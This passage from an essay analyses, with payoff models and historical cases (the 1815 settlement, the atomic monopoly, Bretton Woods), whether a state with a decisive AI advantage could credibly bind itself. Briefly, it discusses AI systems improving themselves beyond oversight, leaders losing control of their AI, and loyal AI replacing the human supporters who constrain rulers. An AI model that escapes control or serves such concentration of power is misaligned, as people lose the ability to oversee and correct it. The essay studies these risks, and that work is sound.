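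4. If the rival holds back, the leader becomes dominant and decides whether to overrun it. If it does not, both sides get 0. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D minus the penalty, while a restrained one gains nothing and still pays the penalty.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, each side would lose 10 in a war, and the rival would lose 50 if the leader overran it. If the penalty for breaking a promise not to overrun the rival is 20, an aggressive leader still gains 80 by breaking it. The rival can work this out, so the penalty does not reassure it. If the penalty is 100 or more, an aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking the promise. Aggressive and non-aggressive leaders then both make the promise and keep it, and the rival has no reason to attack. The penalty, m, must therefore be at least as large as the value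 of dominance, V_D.

The rival in this peaceful outcome never learns which kind of leader it faces. It is safe because the penalty would stop either.

A rival could tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one only if the restrained leader sent a signal that the aggressive one did not. But an aggressive leader will always send the same signal. If it refuses, it reveals itself and the rival attacks, so it loses 10. If it sends the signal, it can later choose between overrunning the rival and keeping its word, so it gets at least 0.

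Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might also fear leaving its advantage unused, because the rival could then develop powerful AI of its own. Let r be the leader's loss if that happened. The two kinds of leader act differently if r is at least the cost of war and the penalty is at least the gain from dominance plus the cost of war. In the example, r must be at least 10 and the penalty at least 110. The aggressive leader then prefers to fight at once, since neither breaking the promise nor keeping it would leave it better off. The rival can therefore identify an aggressive leader, but the result is the war that the signal was supposed to prevent.

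Sunk costs cannot separate the two kinds of leader even with this exception. A restrained leader gains only 10 by avoiding war, so it will give up at most 10 to reassure the rival. An aggressive leader avoids the same war and also wins dominance, so it would give up as much as 110. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

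Reducible costs work under the same condition as tied hands. If the leader deposits 100 and loses the deposit when it breaks its promise, even an aggressive leader will keep the promise. Unlike tied hands, this doesn't rely on voters or foreign governments to impose the punishment. But the leader must deposit something it values as much as dominance, and someone must keep the deposit out of reach of a power that could overrun anybody. Patell and Guest consider escrow, weapons that cannot fire first and automatic penalties for this purpose, but call them all speculative.

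In the game, both sides know the value of dominance. No real government could estimate it with any confidence, so a rival would probably want a penalty well above its best guess.

### How doubt can keep the peace

The rival does not have to be certain that it is safe in order to wait. Let p be the chance that the leader will eventually overrun it. If the rival waits, its expected loss is 50p, and if it attacks, it loses 10, so it will wait as long as p is 20% or less. In general, the threshold is c/V_B, the loss from war divided by the loss from being overrun.

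Patell and Guest derive this threshold for the type-shift problem, where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive after making its promise. With their payoffs, a penalty of 100 would restrain even a leader that had turned aggressive. The risk therefore matters when the penalty is smaller, or when the new leader values dominance more than the rival had allowed for, for example at 150.

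The same arithmetic applies to other doubts. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to overrun others. Suppose the rival puts the three probabilities at 50%, 80% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it. The chance that the leader will overrun it is then 24%, and its expected loss from waiting is 12, so it attacks. If some American measure lowers the last probability to 50%, the overall chance falls to 20% and the rival waits.

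If the rival is certain that the United States will become dominant, the same measure would reduce its expected loss from 30 to 25, and it would still attack. So Patell and Guest think modest measures, such as an appointment or a new law, might be enough for a rival with doubts but probably not for one that is certain. Even then, they think a believable promise may be possible with major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

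The leader can also make waiting more attractive to its rival. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. If the rival expected to gain 5 from these uses as long as the leader left it alone, the threshold would rise from 20% to about 27%.

Two simplifications in the game make war look more tempting than it probably is. First, an attack always succeeds. If it worked only half the time, and a failed attack left the leader's plans unchanged, the rival would tolerate up to a 40% chance of being overrun. Second, war harms the rival much less than losing its independence would. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 40 because both sides had nuclear weapons, the rival would attack only if the chance of being overrun was above 80%.

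Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give similar reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may be unable to destroy a rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

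That last condition is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on doubt, because the progress that brings a leader closer to dominance would also convince its rivals that dominance is possible. In the example, if the first two probabilities rose to 100% while the third stayed at 50%, the rival's expected loss would jump from 10 to 25. A promise that had been good enough for years could fail within months, and the rival would have little time left to act. Measures that rely on doubt seem most useful for gaining time for something stronger.

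### Should rivals rely on a promise at all?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states cannot trust a rival that alone has superintelligence. Russia, they say, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. They propose that states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects before those projects succeed, and announce in advance how they would escalate if the rival continued. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. Hendrycks developed this proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. He and Khoja describe the threat of sabotage as "an effort to maintain some balance of power".

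Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of deliberately building trust. They seem to be right on this narrow point. Apart from the example of Russia, Hendrycks and Khoja offer little evidence that trust is impossible, and in the game a rival needs only enough trust to make waiting better than attacking.

However, the possibility of sabotage makes this much harder to achieve. If a cyberattack could stop the leader's project at a loss of 2 instead of 10, the rival would act whenever it saw more than a 4% chance of being overrun. Few promises between adversaries could make the rival 96% confident that it would not be. The danger of escalation raises the threshold. If half of all cyberattacks led to a war with a further loss of 10, the expected loss from an attack would be 7 and the threshold would be 14%.

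Escalation is also one of the main objections to MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that once AI projects become hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Critics at the research organisation RAND add that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend resources on protection, and that it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is plausible, but it would only slow a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to something more stable.

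*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. The institute favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Abecassis argues that AI systems improving themselves could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the process at months to years. Neither side can settle this yet, and the value of sabotage as a deterrent depends heavily on how much time rivals would have.

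Others would prefer that nobody build the technology. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that a leader could avoid provoking an attack only if its rivals were unaware of the danger, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals believed they might win. The leader would have no reason to race unaware rivals, and a project that needs so much energy and hardware is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals who think they can win must be close behind, which leaves no time to make the system safe.

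They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Payoffs that fit their description are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They want inspections to provide that confidence. The result depends on the assumption that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint, because the winner might lose control of its system or see its own democracy collapse. A government that thought it could avoid both outcomes would value winning more highly, and if it valued winning above 10, it would race whatever the other side did.

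A ban may also become harder to enforce over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also see a problem with the strategy of restraint, since even a sincere promise not to trample anyone would not protect anyone if the leader lost control of its AI. A system that reliably refused to attack other countries would help with both dangers, but building one would require a kind of control that nobody has yet achieved.

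A balance of power or a ban would spare rivals from trusting a leader they can no longer punish. Either would make the leader a near-equal again, so others could still enforce its agreements. In the game, even an aggressive leader would accept this if the alternative were war, since its payoff is 0 from peace and −10 from war. But it would accept only if it believed its rivals would attack. If nuclear weapons make an attack unlikely, the leader has less reason to give up its lead or to promise restraint.

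## What a power already dominant would gain by binding itself

A rising leader makes promises because its rivals can still hurt it. Rivals cannot hurt a dominant power, so any reason it has to bind itself must involve people whose help it wants or its own future choices. One old argument holds that such a power cannot bind itself at all.

### Hobbes's objection

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign cannot bind himself by law. The sovereign, who may be one man or an assembly, can make and repeal laws, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him by repealing it. For Hobbes, this means that he was free of it all along, because "he that can bind, can release". If a king signs a charter limiting his own powers, and he alone can enforce it, he has only announced what he intends to do for now.

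Economists reached a similar view through the Coase theorem. If people can bargain freely and enforce their agreements, they should find every deal that benefits both sides, whoever has the upper hand. In the political version, a bad policy wastes something, so ruler and ruled should be able to agree on a better one and share the gain. Daron Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argued that this fails because no one stands above the ruler to enforce the agreement.

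Suppose investors could spend 30 to open a mine that would yield 100. If the ruler took only 50, the investors would make a profit of 20. But once the mine is open the ruler can take all 100. The investors know this, so they never open it, and the ruler gets nothing.

It is tempting to conclude from the lack of an enforcer that a dominant power has no need to make promises. The mine shows why that is wrong. The ruler loses 50 because nobody can believe him, and he would pay up to 50 for a way to be believed. (In a laboratory test of the theorem, *The Political Coase Theorem*, players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes, even when those ways were unevenly divided between them.)

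Hobbes's argument also applies only to restraints that the sovereign can lift at will. A king who tears down his own fortress can reverse that only by rebuilding it, which takes years and which everyone can see. A dominant power could therefore bind itself by giving up part of its power, perhaps to AI systems that enforce a constitution, but it would need a good reason to do so.

### Lenders and supporters

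One reason to accept limits is to borrow more cheaply. Lenders who can earn 5% elsewhere, and who see a one-in-five chance that a king will repay nothing, need about 31% interest to do as well on average. If they are sure he will default, no rate is high enough. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the English Crown escaped this problem by accepting limits on its power after 1688. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, the government's debt then rose sharply while the cost of financing it fell sharply. Other causes contributed, but the Crown became better able to pursue its own goals, such as winning wars with France.

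Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) applied a similar idea to the captains who put a ruler in power. A leader promises them rewards for fighting, but once he has won he can rule without most of them, at least until the next fight.

In his numerical example, an island yields 90 a year to whoever rules it. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler must then fight. A side with twice as many captains as its opponent wins about 74% of the time. Each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. When the two sides are equal, a captain will fight only if he expects an income of at least 2.5 a year for as long as his leader stays in power.

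With 30 captains on each side, the ruler pays out 75 a year and keeps 15. That income, which lasts until he loses a battle, is worth 100 to him. If he stopped paying everyone, he would keep the full 90 a year until the next challenger came, then fall because nobody would fight for him. That is worth 360, so any ruler in his position would cheat. Because the captains can work this out, they would never have fought for him.

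Myerson compares rulers by what happens to them if they cheat a captain.

| Ruler | What happens if he cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can still recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | That captain stops supporting him | 12 captains |
| Ruler with a weak court | All the captains stop, and he loses to the next challenger | 16 captains |
| Ruler with a strong court | All the captains stop, and he falls at once | 38 captains |

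If each contender chooses his best number of captains given the others' choices, they all choose 30. Only a leader whose court can depose him can compete. Just before battle, his prospects are worth 50 to him, while a leader without such a court has no supporters, and prospects worth nothing.

A court in this sense is any setting in which supporters learn of each other's grievances. Myerson notes that even a courtier's unexpected absence can warn the rest. But information alone gives the weak court little power over the ruler. In *Accessing the State*, Meng similarly argues that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him.

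A strong court need not share power equally, and Myerson finds that equal sharing would weaken it. If the captains split the revenue evenly, each would want to keep newcomers out because admitting one would cost more. In Myerson's example, such groups would settle at 18 members instead of 30.

The court also protects only its own members. A ruler can cheat outsiders without alarming his supporters, unless they take it as a sign of how he will treat them. Myerson thinks formal constitutions may get their force from this kind of inference. If a leader regularly professed loyalty to a constitution while winning supporters, they would be shocked to see him violate it. A promise to a foreign country might gain some protection in the same way, but only if the leader's supporters cared about it.

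Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers and stayed in power. Myerson treats these as exceptional cases in which early supporters misjudged the leader and suspicion then kept people from acting together against him. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that a court can lose its power to restrain a ruler without any new technology.

### If AI replaces the supporters

Myerson's result depends on his explicit assumptions that challengers keep coming and that the ruler needs people who will fight for him willingly. A decisive strategic advantage would put an end to the challengers, and AI could remove the need for willing fighters.

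Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI systems could do every task an institution needs to survive, and that a dominant institution could build loyal systems that far outnumber everyone else. In Myerson's example, a ruler with no challengers and no captains to pay would keep 90 a year forever, which is worth 1,800 to him, compared with 100 under a strong court. He would have no reason to let a court depose him, and the court would have no army to do it.

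MacAskill imagines that if Stalin could have copied his own mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and would have had no courtiers to reward.

Lenders and investors lose their influence in much the same way. If a government owns the machines that do most of the work, it has little need to borrow from its citizens or to persuade them to open mines.

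How far this goes depends on whether AI systems can be trusted, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that people know less about controlling AI than about controlling one another. Until that changes, a ruler would presumably still rely on the people who train, test and repair the systems. They might be few, but they would be hard to replace and could form a court of their own.

The leader also needs supporters while it is gaining power. In Myerson's model, nobody fights for a leader expected to become a tyrant, so engineers and officials who foresaw this might demand a share of control in advance. Because of the power-shift problem, a promise to share control would protect them only if they kept some control over the AI systems.

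If AI removes the need for willing supporters, it removes one of the main reasons rulers have had for giving other people power over them, and this would affect more people than the courtiers. Myerson writes that from ancient Greece to modern Europe, military competition often drove states to extend political rights because they needed the loyalty of larger forces. He also traces the beginnings of English common law, around 1160, to Henry II's need to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war of equal treatment.

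### When a threat needs a promise

A strong state that wants something from a weaker one can threaten to take it by force. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that for the threat to work, the weaker state must also believe that it will be left alone if it gives in. They argue that greater power makes the threat more believable and this assurance less so, and conclude that powerful states have to cultivate a reputation for restraint.

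Suppose a weak state has territory worth 100 and expects to lose 50 on average if it resists. Its neighbour demands a province worth 20. If the weak state were sure this was the last demand, it would hand the province over. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour will then take the other 80, it expects to lose 60 by giving in, so it resists. If it thinks the chance is only 25%, it expects to lose 40, so it gives in.

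The neighbour therefore gains by being able to promise that it will stop. If its promise were fully believed, it could get a province worth up to 50 without a fight. With a 25% chance of further demands, it could get one worth up to 33, and with a 50% chance it could not get any province this way.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, tries to explain why such threats often fail even though states usually make them against much weaker opponents. In his formal model, a weaker state damages its reputation when it appeases an aggressor. A challenger that recognised this damage could demand less or offer something in return. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage and so to offer too little. His example is the 1939 dispute between the Soviet Union and Finland, which Fearon and Powell also discuss and which ended in a Soviet invasion that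 November. This illustrates the mechanism, but a single case cannot show how common it is.

The wider statistics give only weak support to the idea that strength undermines coercion. Sechser also compiled a dataset covering 1918 to 2001, described in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out that, in tables based on these data, threats by states without nuclear weapons succeed more often than threats by nuclear states, and states do better the weaker they are compared with their opponent. The critic takes this as a sign that something is wrong, since it contradicts a very long tradition of thinking about power. Selection could explain part of the pattern. If strong states often get their way without making a threat, the threats on record will mostly be the hard cases.

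Even if the idea is right, it gives a dominant power little reason to bind itself. The most the stronger side can gain by promising to stop is to avoid a fight. If AI let a state overrun its neighbour with almost no losses or expense, that state would gain almost nothing from being trusted. In Sechser's account, it could also offer better terms rather than bind itself, which would keep all its future options open.

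### Competing with one's later self

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that a monopolist who sells something that lasts, such as land, has to compete with his own later sales, even though he looks as secure in his market as a dominant power does in the world.

Suppose a seller can supply two buyers at no cost. One values the good at 10 and the other at 4. If he charges 10, he sells only to the first buyer and earns 10. If he charges 4, he sells to both and earns 8. He would like to charge 10 and keep the price there, but after the first sale he could earn another 4 by cutting the price for the second buyer. The first buyer expects this and waits. If the buyers don't mind waiting, nobody will pay more than 4, and the seller earns 8. If he could bind himself never to cut the price, he would earn 10.

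Impatience helps the seller a little. If a sale next period is worth 90% as much to everyone as a sale now, the first buyer will pay 4.6 today to avoid waiting. The seller earns that 4.6 plus a later sale worth 3.6 today, for a total of 8.2. If a sale next period is worth only half as much as a sale now, he earns 9. Experimenters have since tested in the laboratory whether real sellers and buyers behave this way.

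In this example, self-binding benefits the seller at other people's expense. Both buyers would get the good, which is worth 14 to them in total, if the seller did not bind himself. Binding himself leaves the second buyer without it, even though that buyer and the seller would both like to trade. A dominant power that sold other countries access to its AI systems could have the same motive, and might bind itself never to sell that access cheaply.

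Coase also suggested a partial answer to Hobbes's objection. The monopolist can lease the good instead of selling it. If he cuts the rent next year, the cut applies to everything he has leased, so he no longer wants to make it. Nobody has to hold him to a promise, because leasing has changed his incentives.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar problem in governments that want only what is best for their citizens. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose 20 families would each gain 2 by living beside a river, provided that a dam protects them. The dam costs taxpayers 50, and without it floods would destroy property worth 80. The government would prefer the families to stay away, because their total gain of 40 does not justify the dam. But once they have moved in, it should spend 50 to save 80. The families know this, so they move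 in. The country ends up 10 worse off than if the government could have refused the dam in advance and been believed.

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out. Patents raise the same problem. Once a drug exists, the government would do the most good by letting everyone copy it, but companies that expected this would not develop the drug.

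Great power and good forecasting do not solve this problem, since the government in the example makes the right choice at every moment. The ability to give orders would solve it, because a government that can forbid people to build on the flood plain does not need to promise anything about dams. In such cases a dominant power can bind others without binding itself. It cannot so easily order people to have good ideas or to tell it the truth, so it would still have reason to make promises to inventors and informants. That reason would weaken if AI systems supplied the ideas and information instead.

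### Successors, factions and changes of mind

Factions inside a dominant power would compete to control it, and they can be near-equal rivals even if the power has no rival abroad. They would have the same reason to make a deal as the two governments in Moorhouse's example. AI gives them more to lose, because a faction that gained sole control of the army's AI systems could permanently exclude the others from power. Like the governments, they would have to make the deal before one side had won.

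A ruler with no rivals at home may still worry about his successor. Suppose he values the freedom he would lose under constitutional limits at 10 and the damage a bad successor would do at 40. The limits are worth having if the chance of a bad successor is above 25%. The ruler would prefer limits that begin when he leaves office. But Hobbes's argument then applies to the heir, who would inherit the power to repeal them, so the limits must be ones the heir can't undo. The ruler could keep an override for himself, but anyone who seized it in a coup would have unlimited power. A ruler who feared that enough might destroy the override and accept the limits himself.

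A ruler with AI would still have this fear of successors unless AI also removed the need for them. MacAskill thinks technology developed after AGI could let people live indefinitely or be succeeded by copies of themselves. A ruler who lived indefinitely would have to worry only about what he himself might do later.

A dominant power might worry a great deal about its aims drifting. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how an institution could guard against this. It could regularly restore an unaltered copy of an original AI system and ask it to judge difficult questions, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories. An extremely cautious institution might prevent any reasoning that could lead it to change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

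People might do something similar to themselves. MacAskill suggests that future technology may let people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious believer could make his faith immune to any new evidence. A party member could prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure might push ordinary people to lock in whatever views their community considers decent.

Fixing one's own preferences is the most complete self-binding anyone has proposed. A ruler bound by a treaty may one day persuade the other party to change it, but a ruler who has fixed his own preferences will never want to change them. The fear of changing one's mind seems to be the reason for a dominant power to bind itself that AI weakens least. But unlike the need for soldiers or lenders, that fear gives the ruler no reason to let anyone else have a say.

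### Binding oneself to keep questions open

A leader could also distrust its current aims. Most past societies held values that their descendants rejected, and a leader that took this seriously would want to discover its own mistakes. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older generations die and newer ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it may depend on new minds forming their views without too much pressure from those already in charge. AI would let a ruler decide in advance what most new minds would value. An ethical leader might therefore bind itself not to do this, or share power with groups that disagree with it.

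Such a promise would fix a procedure and leave the result open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run, and they give democratic decision-making as an example of a goal that AI systems could preserve.

One objection is that a leader with these doubts should promise nothing, because it can choose each year to share power, as it can to be generous. The promise seems unnecessary if the leader is sincere, and an insincere leader would not make it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change.

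The reply is strong if the leader's motives will stay as they are. The type-shift problem is a reason to doubt that they will, particularly after years in which nobody could contradict it. A leader that is sincere today might abandon the debate as soon as it begins to lose the argument. It therefore has to compare two risks. Let a be the chance that it will later drop the procedure for a bad reason and L the resulting loss. Let b be the chance that it will have a good reason to drop the procedure and G the loss from being unable to. If we ignore everything else, the promise is worth making when

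aL > bG.

If there is a 30% chance of a bad turn and the loss would be 50, the promise avoids an average loss of 15. If there is also a 10% chance that the procedure is seriously flawed, and keeping it would then cause a loss of 100, the promise adds an average loss of 10 and is still worth making. If the chance of a serious flaw is 20%, the added loss averages 20, and the leader should stay flexible.

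Nobody could estimate these numbers well, and the leader is badly placed to try, because almost any later change in its aims will look to it now like a change for the worse, even one that comes from learning something. This favours promises that protect other people's ability to object over promises that protect the leader's current opinions, though both bind the leader.

Hobbes's objection applies again to a promise of the first kind. Others can hold the leader to a fair debate only if they can stop it from ending the debate, and then it no longer dominates them in that respect. The leader would have to give up that part of its power while nobody could force it to, and before its motives had a chance to change.

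## What history shows about settlements by victors and by equals

Several past powers promised to limit themselves when they were much stronger than everyone around them. None had a decisive strategic advantage, so their conduct is only a rough guide to what a truly dominant power would do. But for each promise, we can ask who could have enforced it, how long it lasted and who ended it, and compare the answers with the record of settlements between equals.

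### Victors who limited themselves

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asks what states do with their new power after winning major wars. A victor can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its lead to build an order that will last after its power fades. Ikenberry argues that powerful states do try to build such orders, and that the result depends on how well they can make commitments and restrain their power. Because weaker states fear that the victor will exploit or abandon them, the victor accepts rules and regular consultation that limit what it can do, and in return they accept an order that suits it.

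Restraint is a kind of investment for the victor. Suppose it can extract 10 a year by force for 20 years, until its lead fades, and 3 a year after that. A settlement that others accept willingly gives it 7 a year throughout. With the settlement, it is 60 behind after 20 years, then gains 4 a year and breaks even 35 years after the war. If it expected its lead to last forever, it would expect the settlement to lose it 3 a year. This reason for restraint therefore depends on the victor expecting to decline, and a power with a decisive strategic advantage, by definition, does not expect to.

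Ikenberry's first example of a leading power is Britain in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon. Roland's (2003) review summarises his argument that Britain restrained its power and the other great powers committed themselves to "a process of permanent diplomacy by conference". Britain gave back many of the colonies it had captured and promised to meet its allies regularly. But it refused to let the peace conference discuss the rules of war at sea, where its lead was greatest. Russia had a far larger army, so the other powers could have resisted a British breach in Europe but not at sea. Britain was also the first to pull away. It disliked its allies' plans for suppressing revolutions and stopped attending their congresses after 1822. The powers continued to consult each other more loosely until Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854.

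In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson offered to commit the United States to a League of Nations, whose members would promise to protect one another's territory. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In the final vote, in March 1920, it fell seven votes short, so the United States never joined. America's allies had negotiated with a president who could not deliver what he promised, and no foreign government could change the result.

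The United States was stronger still in 1945. According to Roland, Ikenberry holds that it created two orders after World War II, one to contain the Soviet Union and one among the Western democracies. The second included NATO, the military alliance founded in 1949. No ally could have forced the United States to defend Europe, and any member can leave NATO after a year's notice. Allies could only withdraw their own cooperation, as France did in 1966 when it left the joint command and told American troops to go. Even so, the alliance has lasted more than 75 years. Ikenberry attributes this partly to the spread of democracy, since foreigners can watch an open government make decisions and lobby it.

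Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls Ikenberry's *After Victory* a "hugely successful first step" but doubts its main theoretical claim, that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon. Realists, who think that states respond to power more than to rules, can explain American restraint after 1945 without those institutions. They can argue that the United States held back because it was competing with the Soviet Union for Western Europe and needed the governments there to stay on its side.

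The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested whether institutions could restrain the United States once the Soviet Union was gone. The United States attacked without a new authorisation from the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, and nothing in NATO or the United Nations stopped it. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisits his argument in light of that war and China's rise. The lack of allied support did make the war more expensive for the United States. In 1991, when it fought Iraq with broad support, other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost, but in 2003 it paid for nearly everything itself. These institutions seem to have made acting alone more expensive, but a much richer hegemon would hardly notice the added cost.

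The choice of cases also makes restraint look more common than it was. Ikenberry studies wars that ended in general settlements, and in each the victor had a large say over when and on what terms to settle. The Soviet Union was also a victor in 1945, and it imposed governments on Eastern Europe that lasted until 1989. With so few cases, it is hard to separate a leading state's willingness to bind itself from the circumstances that made doing so convenient.

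### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, which makes those years perhaps the closest historical parallel to a large lead in AI. The United States offered to give up its monopoly. The first version of the offer was a report released in March 1946 by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape the report.

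The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors alone could never stop governments from secretly diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any national mine or enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, which is easier to detect than misuse of a legal one. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would need about a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

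In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Until then it would keep its bombs and factories, and would release its technical knowledge in stages.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban the weapons first, destroy them within three months, and work out arrangements for control later. He refused to give up the veto. The Soviet government expected Western countries to have a majority on the authority, which would own Soviet mines and send foreigners into a closed country. The Soviet Union would also have had to give up its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. The American government was equally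 unwilling to disarm on the basis of a Soviet signature.

Either sequence required one side to trust the other during the transition, and under the American one it was the weaker side that had to trust the stronger. If the United States had kept its bombs after others had submitted to control, no country could have made it disarm. Even if it had kept its word, its scientists would have known how to build the bomb, so it would have had a head start if the system collapsed. The plan would have bound other countries at once, but the United States only once it judged that they had all complied.

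The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent. A more generous offer probably would not have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, before either plan existed. Congress was also moving away from sharing, and in August 1946 it passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to make the bomb. The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

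During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, although a few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought it should threaten war if Moscow refused international control of atomic energy. This restraint is weaker evidence of self-control than it looks, because the monopoly never gave the United States an easy way to win. In mid-1946 it had about nine bombs, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. We therefore don't know what the United States would have done if it could have won easily.

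### Two promises about money

Lenders had reason to distrust the English Crown before it accepted limits on its power. In 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his bankers. In 1688 Parliament's leaders helped drive out his brother, James II, and the new monarchs accepted that they could not tax or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast report that government debt was about £1 million in 1688, nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The government paid 14% on a long-term loan in 1693 and 3% on loans in the 1730s.

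Later work questions how much of this the constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688 and moved with wars and political unrest. Those costs also followed Dutch interest rates, which an English constitution could not have controlled. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no break in private rates of return around 1688, although one would expect a break if property had suddenly become safer. David Stasavage, a political scientist, argued that lenders' confidence depended on whether the Whigs, many lenders' party, controlled Parliament.

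The fall from 14% to 3% therefore overstates the immediate benefit of the promise. The growth of the debt is stronger evidence that the promise mattered, since investors lent the government sums that the Stuart kings could not have raised. Stasavage's point also fits the type-shift problem, because lenders paid attention to who held power as well as to the rules.

Parliament could enforce this promise because it controlled taxes and had already helped remove one king. Its position resembled Myerson's strong court, in which supporters can depose a ruler who cheats. The arrangement has never formally ended. But the king was not dominant even at home, and he needed the money to fight France, so the case is evidence about rulers who depend on others.

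The American promise to exchange dollars for gold was much harder to enforce. Under the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, foreign governments could exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. Each could protect itself by doing so, as France did in the 1960s. But this was a weak threat, because the gold would run out if many governments asked for it at once, and because the countries holding the most dollars also depended on American troops. In 1967, during negotiations over the cost of those troops, the head of West Germany's central bank promised in writing not to convert its dollars.

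By 1971 the United States had about $10 billion of gold, and foreign governments held much more than that in dollars. On 15 August President Nixon suspended the exchange of their dollars for gold without consulting them. He also put a 10% surcharge on imports to push other countries to raise the value of their currencies, which they did in December. Nixon had called the suspension temporary, but the United States never resumed the exchange, and by 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed.

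The American promise to exchange dollars for gold lasted 27 years, and the main European currencies were freely convertible for less than half of that time. The United States ended the promise when keeping it became expensive, and the dollar remained the world's main reserve currency anyway. Most of the countries in a position to enforce the promise were allies that relied on the United States for their defence, which probably weakened it more than anything in its wording did.

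### Whether peace lasts after a civil war

These few settlements between states do not show how often a winner's peace outlasts a negotiated one. Scholars have counted outcomes in civil wars, where one side often wins completely. The question matters to many countries, since about half of those that have had a civil war since 1945 have had at least two, according to a US Army War College monograph by David Mason.

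The political scientist Harrison Wagner predicted that negotiated settlements of civil wars would break down more often than victories, because groups that share power keep the ability to fight, while defeat destroys the loser's organisation. Licklider (1995) tested this on 91 wars in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*. The prediction held only for wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion, but in those wars genocide was more likely after a victory than after a negotiated settlement.

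Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) examined wars from 1940 onwards and counted a war as over only after five years without violence. In a negotiated settlement, neither side admits defeat and both accept terms for governing the country. A cease-fire stops the fighting without such terms.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
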